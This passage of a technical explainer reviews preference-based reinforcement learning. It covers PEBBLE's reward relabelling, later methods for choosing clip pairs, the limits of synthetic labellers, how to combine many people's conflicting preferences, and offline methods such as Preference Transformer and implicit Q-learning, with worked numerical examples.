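2. The algorithm picks $M$ pairs of clips from the replay buffer, and the labeller compares them.
3. The algorithm refits the reward model, an average of three networks, to all the labels so far, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as before.
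4. The new reward model scores every transition in the buffer again, and these scores replace the old ones.
5. The agent acts for $K$ steps, storing each transition with its current reward, and updates its policy from random samples of the buffer. The algorithm then returns to step 2, until the labels run out.

For the simulated walking robots, $K$ was 20,000 steps, or about 20 runs. With a budget of 1,400 labels, a two-legged walker got 140 queries in each of ten rounds, and a four-legged robot got 70 in each of twenty rounds.

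### Exploring without labels

Clips of an untrained policy tell a labeller little, so PEBBLE spends the first steps looking for variety. It rewards each state according to how far it lies from states already in the buffer:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ in the buffer. If the agent has been in very similar postures many times, the neighbour is close and the reward is low. A distance of 0.1 gives a reward of −2.3, 1 gives 0, and 3 gives 1.1. Lee and colleagues derive this reward from the *entropy* of the states, which is highest when visits spread evenly. Calculating entropy exactly requires knowing how densely the agent visits each region, so they use the distance to a neighbour, which is easier to compute.

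The bonus contains no information about the task, so an agent might learn to roll, kick or fall in several ways. But the labeller can then start by comparing behaviours that differ. The exploration steps are also useful later, because step 4 replaces their bonuses with task rewards once a reward model exists.

### A reward that goes from 0.2 to 0.9

PEBBLE trains its policy with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an off-policy method that learns a Q-function and a policy together. For each stored transition, in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and arrived in $s'$, SAC moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

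$$y = r + \gamma\, V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the current estimate of the value of the next state, including a bonus for keeping actions varied. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q-value. The target needs only one transition, and it doesn't matter which policy produced it. This is why SAC can reuse old experience, and it is also why old rewards do so much damage.

Suppose a walking robot plants its foot firmly early in training. The reward model has been trained on few labels and gives the step 0.2, which goes into the buffer. After the next round of labels, the model would give the same step 0.9. If the next state is worth 5.0 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target should now be $0.9 + 4.95 = 5.85$, but the stored reward still gives $0.2 + 4.95 = 5.15$. Suppose the robot then tries a shuffle from the same state. The shuffle gets a reward of 0.4 and leads to an equally good state,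 so its target is 5.35. The Q-function ranks the shuffle above the firm step, and the policy learns to shuffle, even though the current reward model scores the firm step more than twice as high.

The error also builds up over time, because each target includes an estimate of later rewards. At a discount of 0.99, an endless walk with a reward of 0.2 per step has a value of 20, and one with a reward of 0.9 per step has a value of 90.

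Relabelling replaces the outdated reward in each stored transition. Only the reward came from the model. The state, action and next state record what happened in the simulation, so they remain correct regardless of anyone's preferences. Replacing the reward takes one evaluation of the network per transition, with no new simulation or labels. The Q-function doesn't change immediately and still reflects the old rewards until enough updates with the new targets have corrected it, so the policy takes some time to catch up after each round.

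### Results with a synthetic labeller

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks and on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark that includes opening doors and drawers. They ran each task ten times, with a synthetic labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. As a baseline, they rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO and gave it up to 2,100 labels on the walking and running tasks.

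With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE did as well on those tasks as SAC trained on the true reward. The baseline had more labels but did not match PPO trained on the true reward. On all six arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched SAC and beat the baseline, but these tasks needed far more labels, with budgets from 2,500 to 50,000. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, one person would need between 42 and 69 hours to give 50,000 labels.

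The baseline differed from PEBBLE in its learning algorithm, its lack of exploration and how it chose pairs, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Some of the advantage came from exploration, which also improved the baseline on two of the three walking and running tasks when Lee and colleagues added it. They then tested PEBBLE's components on the four-legged walking task, with 1,400 labels. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration made learning faster and the final policy better. The reward model also learned more from longer clips than from single time steps, which agrees with the 2017 result.

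### Fifty queries for a backflip

The team also labelled some comparisons themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They used 50 queries to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, 50 to teach a cart to swing a pole around, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg.

The 2017 backflip used 900 queries, but the two numbers do not come from a controlled comparison. The teams used different learning algorithms, clip lengths and labellers, and they did not score the flips on a common scale. Each number is how many labels one team gave, which may be more than the robot needed.

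In another experiment, a two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. Lee and colleagues trained a walker with 200 human queries instead, and it used both legs. Neither the benchmark's reward nor a synthetic labeller built from it could have shown that this was an improvement, because the reward already gave the one-legged walk the maximum score.

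### Choosing pairs by entropy

PEBBLE could choose its pairs at random, by disagreement between the three reward networks, or by a third rule, *entropy sampling*. This rule picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to fifty-fifty. For a predicted probability $P$ the entropy is

$$-P \ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P)$$

which is 0.693 when $P$ is 0.5 and 0.325 when $P$ is 0.9. If all three networks predict 0.5, they do not disagree at all, but the entropy is as high as it can be.

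On the four-legged task, entropy and disagreement sampling both beat random choice. Neither helped on the two simpler walking and running tasks. They made little difference on the two simplest arm tasks but generally helped on the other arm tasks. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from labellers whose preferences conflict, also gained only modestly from picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. The amount of behaviour in each query mattered much more than how the pairs were chosen.

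The reward model may predict 0.5 because it has not yet learned which clip is better, in which case a label helps, or because the two clips are about equally good. When the clips are nearly equal, a synthetic labeller still gives the right answer because it can calculate a tiny difference in reward, but a person may have to guess. Several later methods try to find pairs that are both informative and easy to judge.

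### Clips from the same phase of a task

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, consider tasks with several phases. To open a window, for example, a robot arm has to reach the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows the reaching and the other shows the pulling, the labeller is comparing two different jobs, and the answer gives little information about how to do either one well. When the team labelled clips from expert runs, they tended to prefer the clip that came later in the task.

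STAIR therefore favours pairs of clips from the same phase. Nobody has to define the phases, because the algorithm learns a *temporal distance* between states, which is small when the current policy can easily get from one to the other. It does this by training a network to score pairs of states from the same run above pairs from different runs. A clip's time step within its run would be simpler to use, but the phase at a given step changes as the policy improves. An early policy may still be reaching for the handle at a step by which a later one has opened the window. In tests, a version that used the time step did worse.

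The distance between two clips, $d_{\text{phase}}$, is the average of four temporal distances, from the start and end of one clip to the start and end of the other. STAIR combines it with the disagreement between the reward networks, $d_{\text{dis}}$, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = (2 - d_{\text{phase}})(0.1 + d_{\text{dis}})$$

For a pair in nearly the same phase, with a distance of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.5, the score is $1.9 \times 0.6 = 1.14$. For a pair in different phases, with a distance of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.8, it is $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. The algorithm selects the first pair for comparison, although the disagreement is larger for the second.

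The gain was largest when labels were scarce. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate on a door-opening task over five runs with a synthetic labeller.

| Labels | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.0% ± 23.2 | 20.0% ± 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 77.8% ± 11.7 | 28.8% ± 17.0 |
| 5,000 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 85.6% ± 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 92.5% ± 6.5 |

Luan and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, pairing clips at random needs many more labels than pairing them by phase. Their proof uses a simplified task in which the agent moves on to the next phase whatever it does, so it never needs to learn that pulling the handle is better than hovering near it forever. A real robot does need to learn this, and comparisons across phases can help teach it. STAIR ranks such pairs lower but does not exclude them.

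### Clips that look different

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to show people pairs of clips they can tell apart. The algorithm samples pairs at random and keeps the 30% in which the robot's hand moves around most. From these it picks the pairs in which the hand's direction of movement differs most between the two clips. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting places that appear often in the labelled clips but that the agent has rarely visited.

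On six Meta-World tasks with 250 to 1,000 synthetic labels, adding both parts to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86% over five runs per task. Each part also helped when added alone to another algorithm, so better pairs account for only some of the gain. The team then retrained the policies in a simulation matched to a real robot arm, picked each method's best policy, and ran it 20 times per task. Their strongest version opened a real door in 85% of attempts, against 50% for PEBBLE.

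Most clips from a single policy show the same habits, which limits how different they can be. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) train three agents at once and ask the labeller to compare clips from different agents. One agent, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus based on a network that predicts which agent visited a given state. The bonus is 0 if the network assigns probability 1 to the correct agent, and $\ln(1/3) \approx -1.1$ if it cannot distinguish the three and assigns each a probability of one third. On the walking tasks, the bonus is multiplied by a weight of 0.25. The bonus therefore rewards behaviour that is recognisably different from that of the other agents.

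The bonus applies only while an agent's learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, so an agent cannot drift into behaviour that is merely strange. It is also switched off for 5,000 steps after each refit, while the agents adapt to the new reward. After every round of labels, the other two agents restart from a copy of the anchor.

The experiments used a synthetic labeller that answered at random when two clips had nearly the same true return. On a two-legged walking task with 100 labels, where returns within 10% counted as nearly the same, PB² reached a return of about 750, averaged over ten runs. The method of Hu and colleagues, which collects comparisons of the current policy's recent behaviour, reached about 400, and PEBBLE reached about 350. When the labeller made no mistakes, PB² and the method of Hu and colleagues did about equally well.

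Driss and colleagues also tested a version with no bonus, in which each agent followed its own reward network. It did no better than the method of Hu and colleagues, because the networks were so similar that the agents were too. Merk and colleagues had used restarts to make the networks in their drone's ensemble differ more.

### Planning towards what the models don't know

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, change how the agent gathers the experience from which the algorithm picks its pairs. Besides a reward model and a Q-function, the agent learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. With it, the agent can imagine what a sequence of actions would lead to before it moves. At each step it tries out several hundred sequences of 7 or 11 actions, scores them, refines the best ones and carries out only the first action. It then plans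 again from the new state. The score of an imagined sequence of $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\mu_r + \lambda_r \sigma_r + \lambda_d \sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H \big(\mu_q + \lambda_q \sigma_q\big)$$

where $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu_q$ the predicted value at the end of the plan. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value, and the $\lambda$ weights adjust themselves during training. An agent that is unsure what happens when it grips a handle from below therefore has a reason to try it. When the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows a policy that it has been training alongside.

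UBP2 has its own rule for choosing pairs, which adds the mean and standard deviation of the reward networks' probabilities that the first clip wins. A pair given 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 by three networks scores 0.83, while a pair given 0.95 by all three scores 0.95, so the rule can prefer a pair on which the networks already agree. Nabail and colleagues describe it as favouring clips with high predicted reward as well as high uncertainty.

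The comparison of UBP2 versions covers ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 synthetic labels and at least five runs per task. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise it.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty in planning | 74.3% |
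| Without dynamics uncertainty in planning | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Uncertainty about the reward, which the labels are supposed to resolve, made almost no difference to planning. Uncertainty about the dynamics and the rule for choosing pairs mattered most, though results on individual tasks varied a lot between runs. Planning did not always help. On a running task learned from camera images, a method without a dynamics model beat UBP2.

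### How much rests on synthetic labellers

Researchers use synthetic labellers because testing every new algorithm on people would take too long. Lee and colleagues built human failings into the labellers of B-Pref, but many papers still report their main results with a labeller that never makes a mistake. Mistakes can change those results a great deal. On a task in which an arm sweeps a block into a hole, STAIR succeeded 91% of the time with 10,000 perfect labels and 49% of the time when a tenth of the labels were wrong. PEBBLE succeeded 30% of the time under the same errors. On the door-opening task, the same error rate had almost no effect on STAIR. Ni and colleagues also saw large drops on two tasks when they made 10% of the labels wrong.

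The choice of labeller can also change which method appears best. PB² had no clear advantage on the walking tasks until the labeller began guessing on close pairs. Tests with a perfect labeller therefore miss the benefit of choosing clips that are easy to tell apart, and they may overrate rules such as entropy sampling, which select close pairs. Random guessing on close pairs is still a simple model of human error, since people also get tired, misread the camera angle or change their minds about what they want.

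Scores for the same algorithm also vary between papers. On door opening, Ni and colleagues report a 60% success rate for PEBBLE with 1,000 labels, while Luan and colleagues report 28.8% with 2,000. The set-ups differed, so a method's gain can be judged only against the baselines in its own paper.

None of the four later methods trained a policy on human answers. In the closest test, the STAIR researchers looked at 50 pairs per task without knowing which algorithm had chosen them, and judged that STAIR's pairs came from the same phase more often than PEBBLE's did. That supports the idea behind the method but does not show that people label such pairs more accurately, or that a robot learns more from their answers.

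## Pref-GUIDE, 2025: combining the judgments of many people

People often have different preferences, unlike copies of a synthetic labeller, which all answer from the same reward function. When several people label, the aggregation stage has to combine their contradictory answers into one scoring function or keep several. Some contradictions are mistakes, as when a labeller misreads the camera angle. Others are real differences in preference, as when one person wants a robot to be fast and another wants it to be quiet. A single reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss treats both as noise around one set of rewards.

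*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) combined the judgments of 50 people by fitting a reward model to each person's feedback and counting the models' predictions as votes. People rated an agent while they watched it, and the algorithm built comparisons from the ratings, so nobody compared two clips directly.

### Ratings in real time

The ratings come from *GUIDE* (2024), for which Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks. Each person watched an agent learn and rated its behaviour continuously, on a scale from −1 to 1, by hovering a mouse over a window. The three tasks were a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze that the agent sees only in part, and a chase through a similar maze. The dataset has 5 minutes of feedback per person for bowling and 10 minutes for each maze task.

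The system shifted the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, then added them to the game's sparse reward. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the ratings to stand in for the person afterwards. Pref-GUIDE keeps the live phase and replaces this network.

Ji and Chen replace it because people's standards drift. In the first minute, when any movement is welcome, a person might rate wandering at 0.6 and standing still at 0.2. By the eighth minute they expect the agent to head for the treasure, and they rate wandering at 0.1 and standing still at −0.3. A network trained to predict the ratings has to give wandering about 0.35, which matches neither rating. But the person preferred wandering to standing still both times, and a comparison records only that preference.

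For most of the 50 people, Ji and Chen found no clear relation between how similar two moments looked and how similarly the person rated them. Drift may not fully explain this, because each stored moment covers only three frames, while the person had been watching the whole run.

### From ratings to votes

Pref-GUIDE compares only ratings given close together. It takes every run of ten consecutive ratings, which spans 5 seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. The higher-rated moment is preferred unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the range (0.1 on this scale), which counts as a tie. Ten minutes of feedback gives about 1,200 ratings, which form about 10,750 distinct pairs. Because these pairs all come from the same 1,200 ratings, they contain much less information than 10,750 separate answers would.

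The algorithm then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to each person's pairs. Ji and Chen call this version Pref-GUIDE Individual. The voting version adds three steps:

1. For each pair, all 50 models score both moments.
2. A model contributes 1 if it scores the first moment higher, 0 if it scores the second higher, and 0.5 if the scores are within the margin.
3. The average of the 50 votes becomes the pair's new label, and a final reward model is trained on the relabelled pairs.

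If 30 models score the first moment higher, 10 score the second higher and 10 give a tie, the label is $(30 + 5)/50 = 0.70$. A simpler method is to pool everyone's pairs and fit one model, but each pair then has a single label, from whoever was watching that agent. Voting combines 50 models' votes on each pair. Because 49 of those models were trained on other people's agents, the method depends on how well a model generalises from a few minutes of ratings.

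### What the vote improved

After the live phase, the agents trained on the learned rewards for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze tasks. Ji and Chen compared their two versions with the rating-prediction network from GUIDE and with an agent that received only the game's sparse reward. In the mazes, they also compared them with an agent trained on a detailed reward written by experts. They reported results for all 50 people and separately for the 15 with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests, because Zhang and colleagues had found that people with higher scores trained better agents.

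Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE on all three tasks with the top 15 participants, but fell slightly below it on the treasure hunt with all 50. The voting version did best in both groups, and in the mazes it also beat the expert-written reward.

Pooling everyone's data did better than voting in the bowling task but worse in both maze tasks. Replacing the fractional labels with the majority's choice, so that 0.70 becomes 1, made results worse.

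Ji and Chen believe that the vote dilutes the noise from less consistent people. But the top 15, who are 30% of the group, cast between 29.9% and 31.0% of the winning votes, depending on the task. The models of people with low test scores therefore matched the consensus about as often as the others did, so the vote is less likely to have worked by overruling them. All three tasks also have a goal that everybody shares, so the experiment tests whether voting removes error but doesn't show what happens when people want different outcomes.

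### What a pooled fit computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what one Bradley-Terry fit returns when people want different outcomes. They call anything that affects an answer but is not an input to the reward model *hidden context*. The labeller's identity is one example. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of all answers that prefer option $a$ to option $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The *Borda count* of $a$, named after an old voting rule, is its average share over all the options in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

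$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank the options exactly by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly, and a score that can take any value for each option. Without regularisation, the argument is short. At the minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so for every option the predicted wins add up to the actual wins:

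$$\sum_{c} \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c))\big)} = \sum_c p(a,c)$$

The left side increases with the score $\hat u(a)$, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a pooled fit puts red first, even though three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. If green is removed, blue beats red by three to two. Similarly, the ranking of two trajectory clips can depend on which other clips are in the dataset.

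The result also applies to Pref-GUIDE's final model, which is a Bradley-Terry fit to vote shares. Voting changes the counts by giving every person equal weight on every pair, however many labels they gave.

### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 people share a robot that can work fast or slowly. For 60 of them, the fast speed is worth 0.5 more than the slow one. The other 40 find the fast speed frightening, and for them the slow one is worth 3 more. Averaged over all 100 people, the slow speed is worth $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ more.

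If everyone always picks the version they prefer, the fast one wins 60% of the comparisons. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit puts it ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, however strongly the minority feels.

The result is different if each person's answers vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The 60 then choose the fast version only 62.2% of the time, because their preference is weak, while the 40 choose it 4.7% of the time. The fast version wins $0.6 \times 0.622 + 0.4 \times 0.047 \approx 39.2\%$ of comparisons, and the pooled fit puts the slow version ahead by 0.44.

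| Method | Everyone always picks their favourite | Answers vary with strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled fit | Fast, by 0.41 | Slow, by 0.44 |
| One model per person, then a vote | Fast, by 0.41 | Fast, by 0.41 |
| Average of the true values | Slow, by 0.90 | Slow, by 0.90 |
| One reward per person | Fast for 60, slow for 40 | Fast for 60, slow for 40 |

The second row assumes enough answers to fit each person's model correctly. Each of the 60 models then scores the fast version slightly higher, which counts as a full vote. Voting therefore removes people's inconsistency, but also the information it carried about how strong their preferences were. The tie margin can reverse this outcome. If a gap of 0.5 fell within the margin, the 60 models would each contribute half a vote, the fast version's share would be 30%, and the slow version would win.

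Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far noisy answers can make up for the missing information. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. Even when people choose correctly 99.3% of the time between options at opposite ends of the scale, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average value. This is a worst case over all possible populations.

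Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result, that when people report only which option they prefer, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it has. Ratings make this possible if people rate options at their true values, because least-squares regression converges to the average. But people use rating scales differently, and a person who exaggerates gains influence. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences when comparisons are combined by the Borda count.

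### One reward or several

Fitting one reward makes the most sense when the labellers share a goal and differ in skill, because each person provides few labels and pooling lets their errors cancel. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) keeps one shared reward but learns a trust value for each labeller. This value multiplies the difference between the two clips' summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive value means the labeller's answers agree with the reward, a value near zero makes the algorithm ignore them, and a negative value reverses them. Hosseini and colleagues added this to PEBBLE and simulated four labellers, one of whom always gave the wrong answer. On the task of sweeping a block into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, while ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero.

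The method needs a majority of reliable labellers. In a test without a policy, it found the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one adversary, and in none with one reliable labeller and three adversaries. A minority that sincerely wants the opposite gives the same answers as an adversary, so the algorithm would reverse its labels and count them in the majority's favour.

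Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, argue for separate rewards for different users. They simulated users of a kitchen robot who each wanted a different job done, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Their method represents each trajectory as a vector, subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers to some queries set the weights on those directions, which gives that user a personal reward. One version of the method uses information about which user gave each training label, and the other does not.

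| Reward | Two jobs: preferences predicted | Two jobs: policy success | Four jobs: preferences predicted | Four jobs: policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 50.0% | 27.4% | 55.3% | 0.0% |
| Personal, labellers known | 100.0% | 83.4% | 78.4% | 66.1% |
| Personal, labellers anonymous | 90.4% | 33.4% | 72.2% | 4.6% |

With two jobs, the pooled reward predicted users' preferences no better than chance. The anonymous version predicted preferences well but produced poor policies, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak predictor of the robot's behaviour. These users were designed to have conflicting preferences, which favours personal rewards.

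Evidence from real crowds is more mixed. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels from 100 people on simulated walking and running robots. It trained four reward models together, with a network that sets each model's weight according to the clip. The resulting policies scored 84.3 on average, against 77.4 for the same design with a single model. For the same number of pairs, the gap was negligible when the labels came from 10 people and widened as more people contributed. On a window-closing task where labellers almost always agreed, the extra models did not help. Because the weights depend on the clip and not on the person, everybody still gets the same reward, so this method could not give the 60 and the 40 different robots.

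Disagreement may also undermine the query selection that earlier algorithms relied on. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that, on crowd labels, no method fitted the answers well and choosing pairs actively was no better than choosing them at random. The suspected cause is a mixture of conflicting preferences, though the test did not isolate it.

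For language models, *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) reports that separate models preserve minority preferences, but that personalising gains little on data where people mostly agree. *PEBS* (2026) combines one shared model with a small correction for each rater, and pulls each correction towards the group's average. This requires a record of who gave each label.

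## Preference Transformer, 2023: a reward fitted once to a fixed dataset

Every algorithm described so far lets a policy practise in an environment, usually a simulator. Where no good simulator exists and practice on real equipment is slow or dangerous, the only material may be recordings of past behaviour. Offline preference-based reinforcement learning works from such a log alone, and its stages run once, in one direction:

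1. Someone supplies a log of states and actions, without rewards.
2. The algorithm cuts pairs of clips from the log, and a person compares a few hundred of them.
3. The algorithm fits a reward model to the answers.
4. The reward model scores every step in the log.
5. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the scored log.

Step 4 resembles PEBBLE's relabelling but happens only once. The labeller never sees what the new policy does, so nobody can correct a reward that the policy exploits. But the pipeline needs no new behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, point out that showing a labeller existing clips only requires replaying them. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used the pipeline to test a new kind of reward model.

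### Weighting the moments of a clip

The usual reward model scores each step from the current state and action, and the Bradley-Terry formula adds the scores with equal weight. Kim and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. A viewer sees a clip in order, so early events affect how later ones look, and a few striking moments may decide the verdict. Their reward at step $t$ therefore depends on everything in the clip up to $t$, and each reward gets an importance weight that depends on the whole clip:

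$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t\big) + \exp\big(\sum_t w^2_t\, \hat r^2_t\big)}$$

Both numbers come from a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind large language models, which processes a sequence by letting each position draw on others. Its first part goes through the clip in order and produces a vector for each step that summarises the clip so far. A second part turns that vector into a reward $\hat r_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a query vector $q_t$ (which has nothing to do with the queries put to labellers). The better $q_i$ matches $k_t$, the more step $i$ attends to step $t$. The weight of step $t$ is the average attention it gets from all $H$ steps:

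$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{t'})}$$

The weights in a clip add up to 1. The gradient on each step's reward is multiplied by that step's weight, so a label affects the rewards of heavily weighted steps more. Suppose a robot stumbles at the second step of a losing three-step clip, and the model gave that clip a 40% chance of winning. If every step had a weight of 1, training would push all three rewards down with a gradient of 0.4. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the gradients are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.04, so training pushes down the reward for the stumble the most.

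In clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, the learned weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. But the policy never learns from those weights. Each weight depends on what happens later in the clip, and Kim and colleagues score the dataset with $\hat r_t$ alone, which is computed from the preceding steps. If the network gives a stumble a large weight but not a low reward, the scored dataset does not show that the stumble was important.

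### Values from recorded actions only

Ordinary Q-learning sets the target for an action to its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In a fixed dataset, the next action with the highest estimated value may be one that nobody took, so its value is extrapolated from other data. Taking the maximum favours overestimates. An online agent would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't, so the error carries into later targets.

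*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced and Kim and colleagues used, never evaluates an unrecorded action while it learns values. It trains a Q-function with the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, and it trains $V$ on recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

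Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $\tau$ is a number between 0.5 and 1. The minimiser is called an *expectile*. With $\tau = 0.9$, the error from an action whose Q-value lies above $V(s)$ counts nine times as much as an equal error from an action below it. Suppose the log contains three actions from one state, with Q-values of 2, 4 and 6. With $\tau = 0.5$, the fitted value is their mean, 4. With $\tau = 0.9$ it is 5.45, and with $\tau = 0.99$ it is 5.94, close to the Q-value of the best recorded action.

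Using a separate $V$ limits the optimism to the choice of action, while the Q-function averages over chance as usual. If Kostrikov and colleagues had applied the lopsided error directly to the Q-function's targets, it would have overvalued actions that were merely lucky, because a target can also be high when the robot happens to land in a good state.

Alternating the two updates passes value backwards through the recorded runs. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the value of reaching C spreads back to A, and the agent can learn to go from A to C even though no single run covers the whole route. Maze tasks require this "stitching".

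### Copying the better actions

IQL has now learned to score actions, but it does not yet have a policy. Getting one from the finished value functions is *policy extraction* in the narrow sense. IQL does it by weighted imitation: it trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, and gives each one a weight that grows with its advantage $A = Q(s,a) - V(s)$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exp(\beta A)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

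With $\beta = 0$, every weight is 1 and the policy imitates the log. With $\beta = 3$, an action with advantage 0.5 gets a weight of $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, and one with advantage −0.5 gets $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$. If both actions appear equally often in the log for the same state, the policy should choose the better one 95% of the time. If the better action makes up only a tenth of those records, this falls to 69%. A larger $\beta$ would raise both percentages but would base the policy on fewer records.

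The value functions don't depend on the policy, so the policy can be extracted after value learning or alongside it. Researchers can therefore test which of the two steps limits performance. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared weighted imitation with two other ways of extracting a policy from the same value functions, and varied how much data each step received. They ran 15,488 experiments in eight environments. One of the other methods, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy's action in the direction that raises the Q-value, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The other samples several actions from a policy that imitates the recorded data and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

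The policy extraction method often mattered more than the value learning method. DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value function. On a simulated walker with exploratory data, policies extracted from IQL's value functions scored 99 with weighted imitation, 140 with sampling and 191 with DDPG+BC.

Park and colleagues give three reasons. First, weighted imitation can only blend actions from the log. If the log contains torques of 0.2 and 0.6 in some state, with advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, a policy that outputs a single torque settles at about 0.58, even if 0.8 has a higher Q-value. Second, the policy can overfit to a few records that dominate the training, because one record with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts as much as about 3,000 with a weight of $e^2$. Third, every weight is positive, so if each state appears only once in the log, a large network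 can raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad, and end up imitating the log as if there were no weights.

The exception was a large maze with sparse rewards, where value learning mattered more. A simpler value-learning method scored 0 there with all three extraction methods, while IQL scored between 12 and 24.

Recent work has tried other ways to extract a policy. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) train the policy purely by imitation and use the value function to choose among the policy's proposed actions when the robot acts. On 30 goal-reaching tasks, this raised the average success rate with IQL's value function from 47.9% to 68.5%. Values from plain Q-learning also worked well, because they only need to rank actions close to the recorded ones. Park and colleagues had found that this kind of sampling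 usually came second to DDPG+BC, so it is still unclear which method should replace weighted imitation.

All these experiments used a known reward. When the reward is learned from a few hundred comparisons, a method that follows the Q-function more closely may also exploit the reward model's mistakes more thoroughly. As an alternative, *PAWS* (2026) stays closer to what people judged by assigning advantages and weights to whole segments instead of single steps.

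### Scores from human labels

Kim and colleagues tested their reward model on twelve datasets from two public benchmarks for offline learning. Four come from AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a medium or large maze. Four contain runs of a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The last four show people operating a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or move a can.

The paper's authors did the labelling. They watched randomly drawn pairs of three-second clips and chose the better clip or declared a tie. They labelled 100 or 500 pairs per dataset, except the two large mazes, which got 1,000 each. They report that labelling took at most ten minutes per dataset, except for the large mazes and two of the walking and hopping datasets, which took one to two hours. These times are hard to reconcile with the counts, since 500 answers in ten minutes would leave 1.2 seconds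 for each pair.

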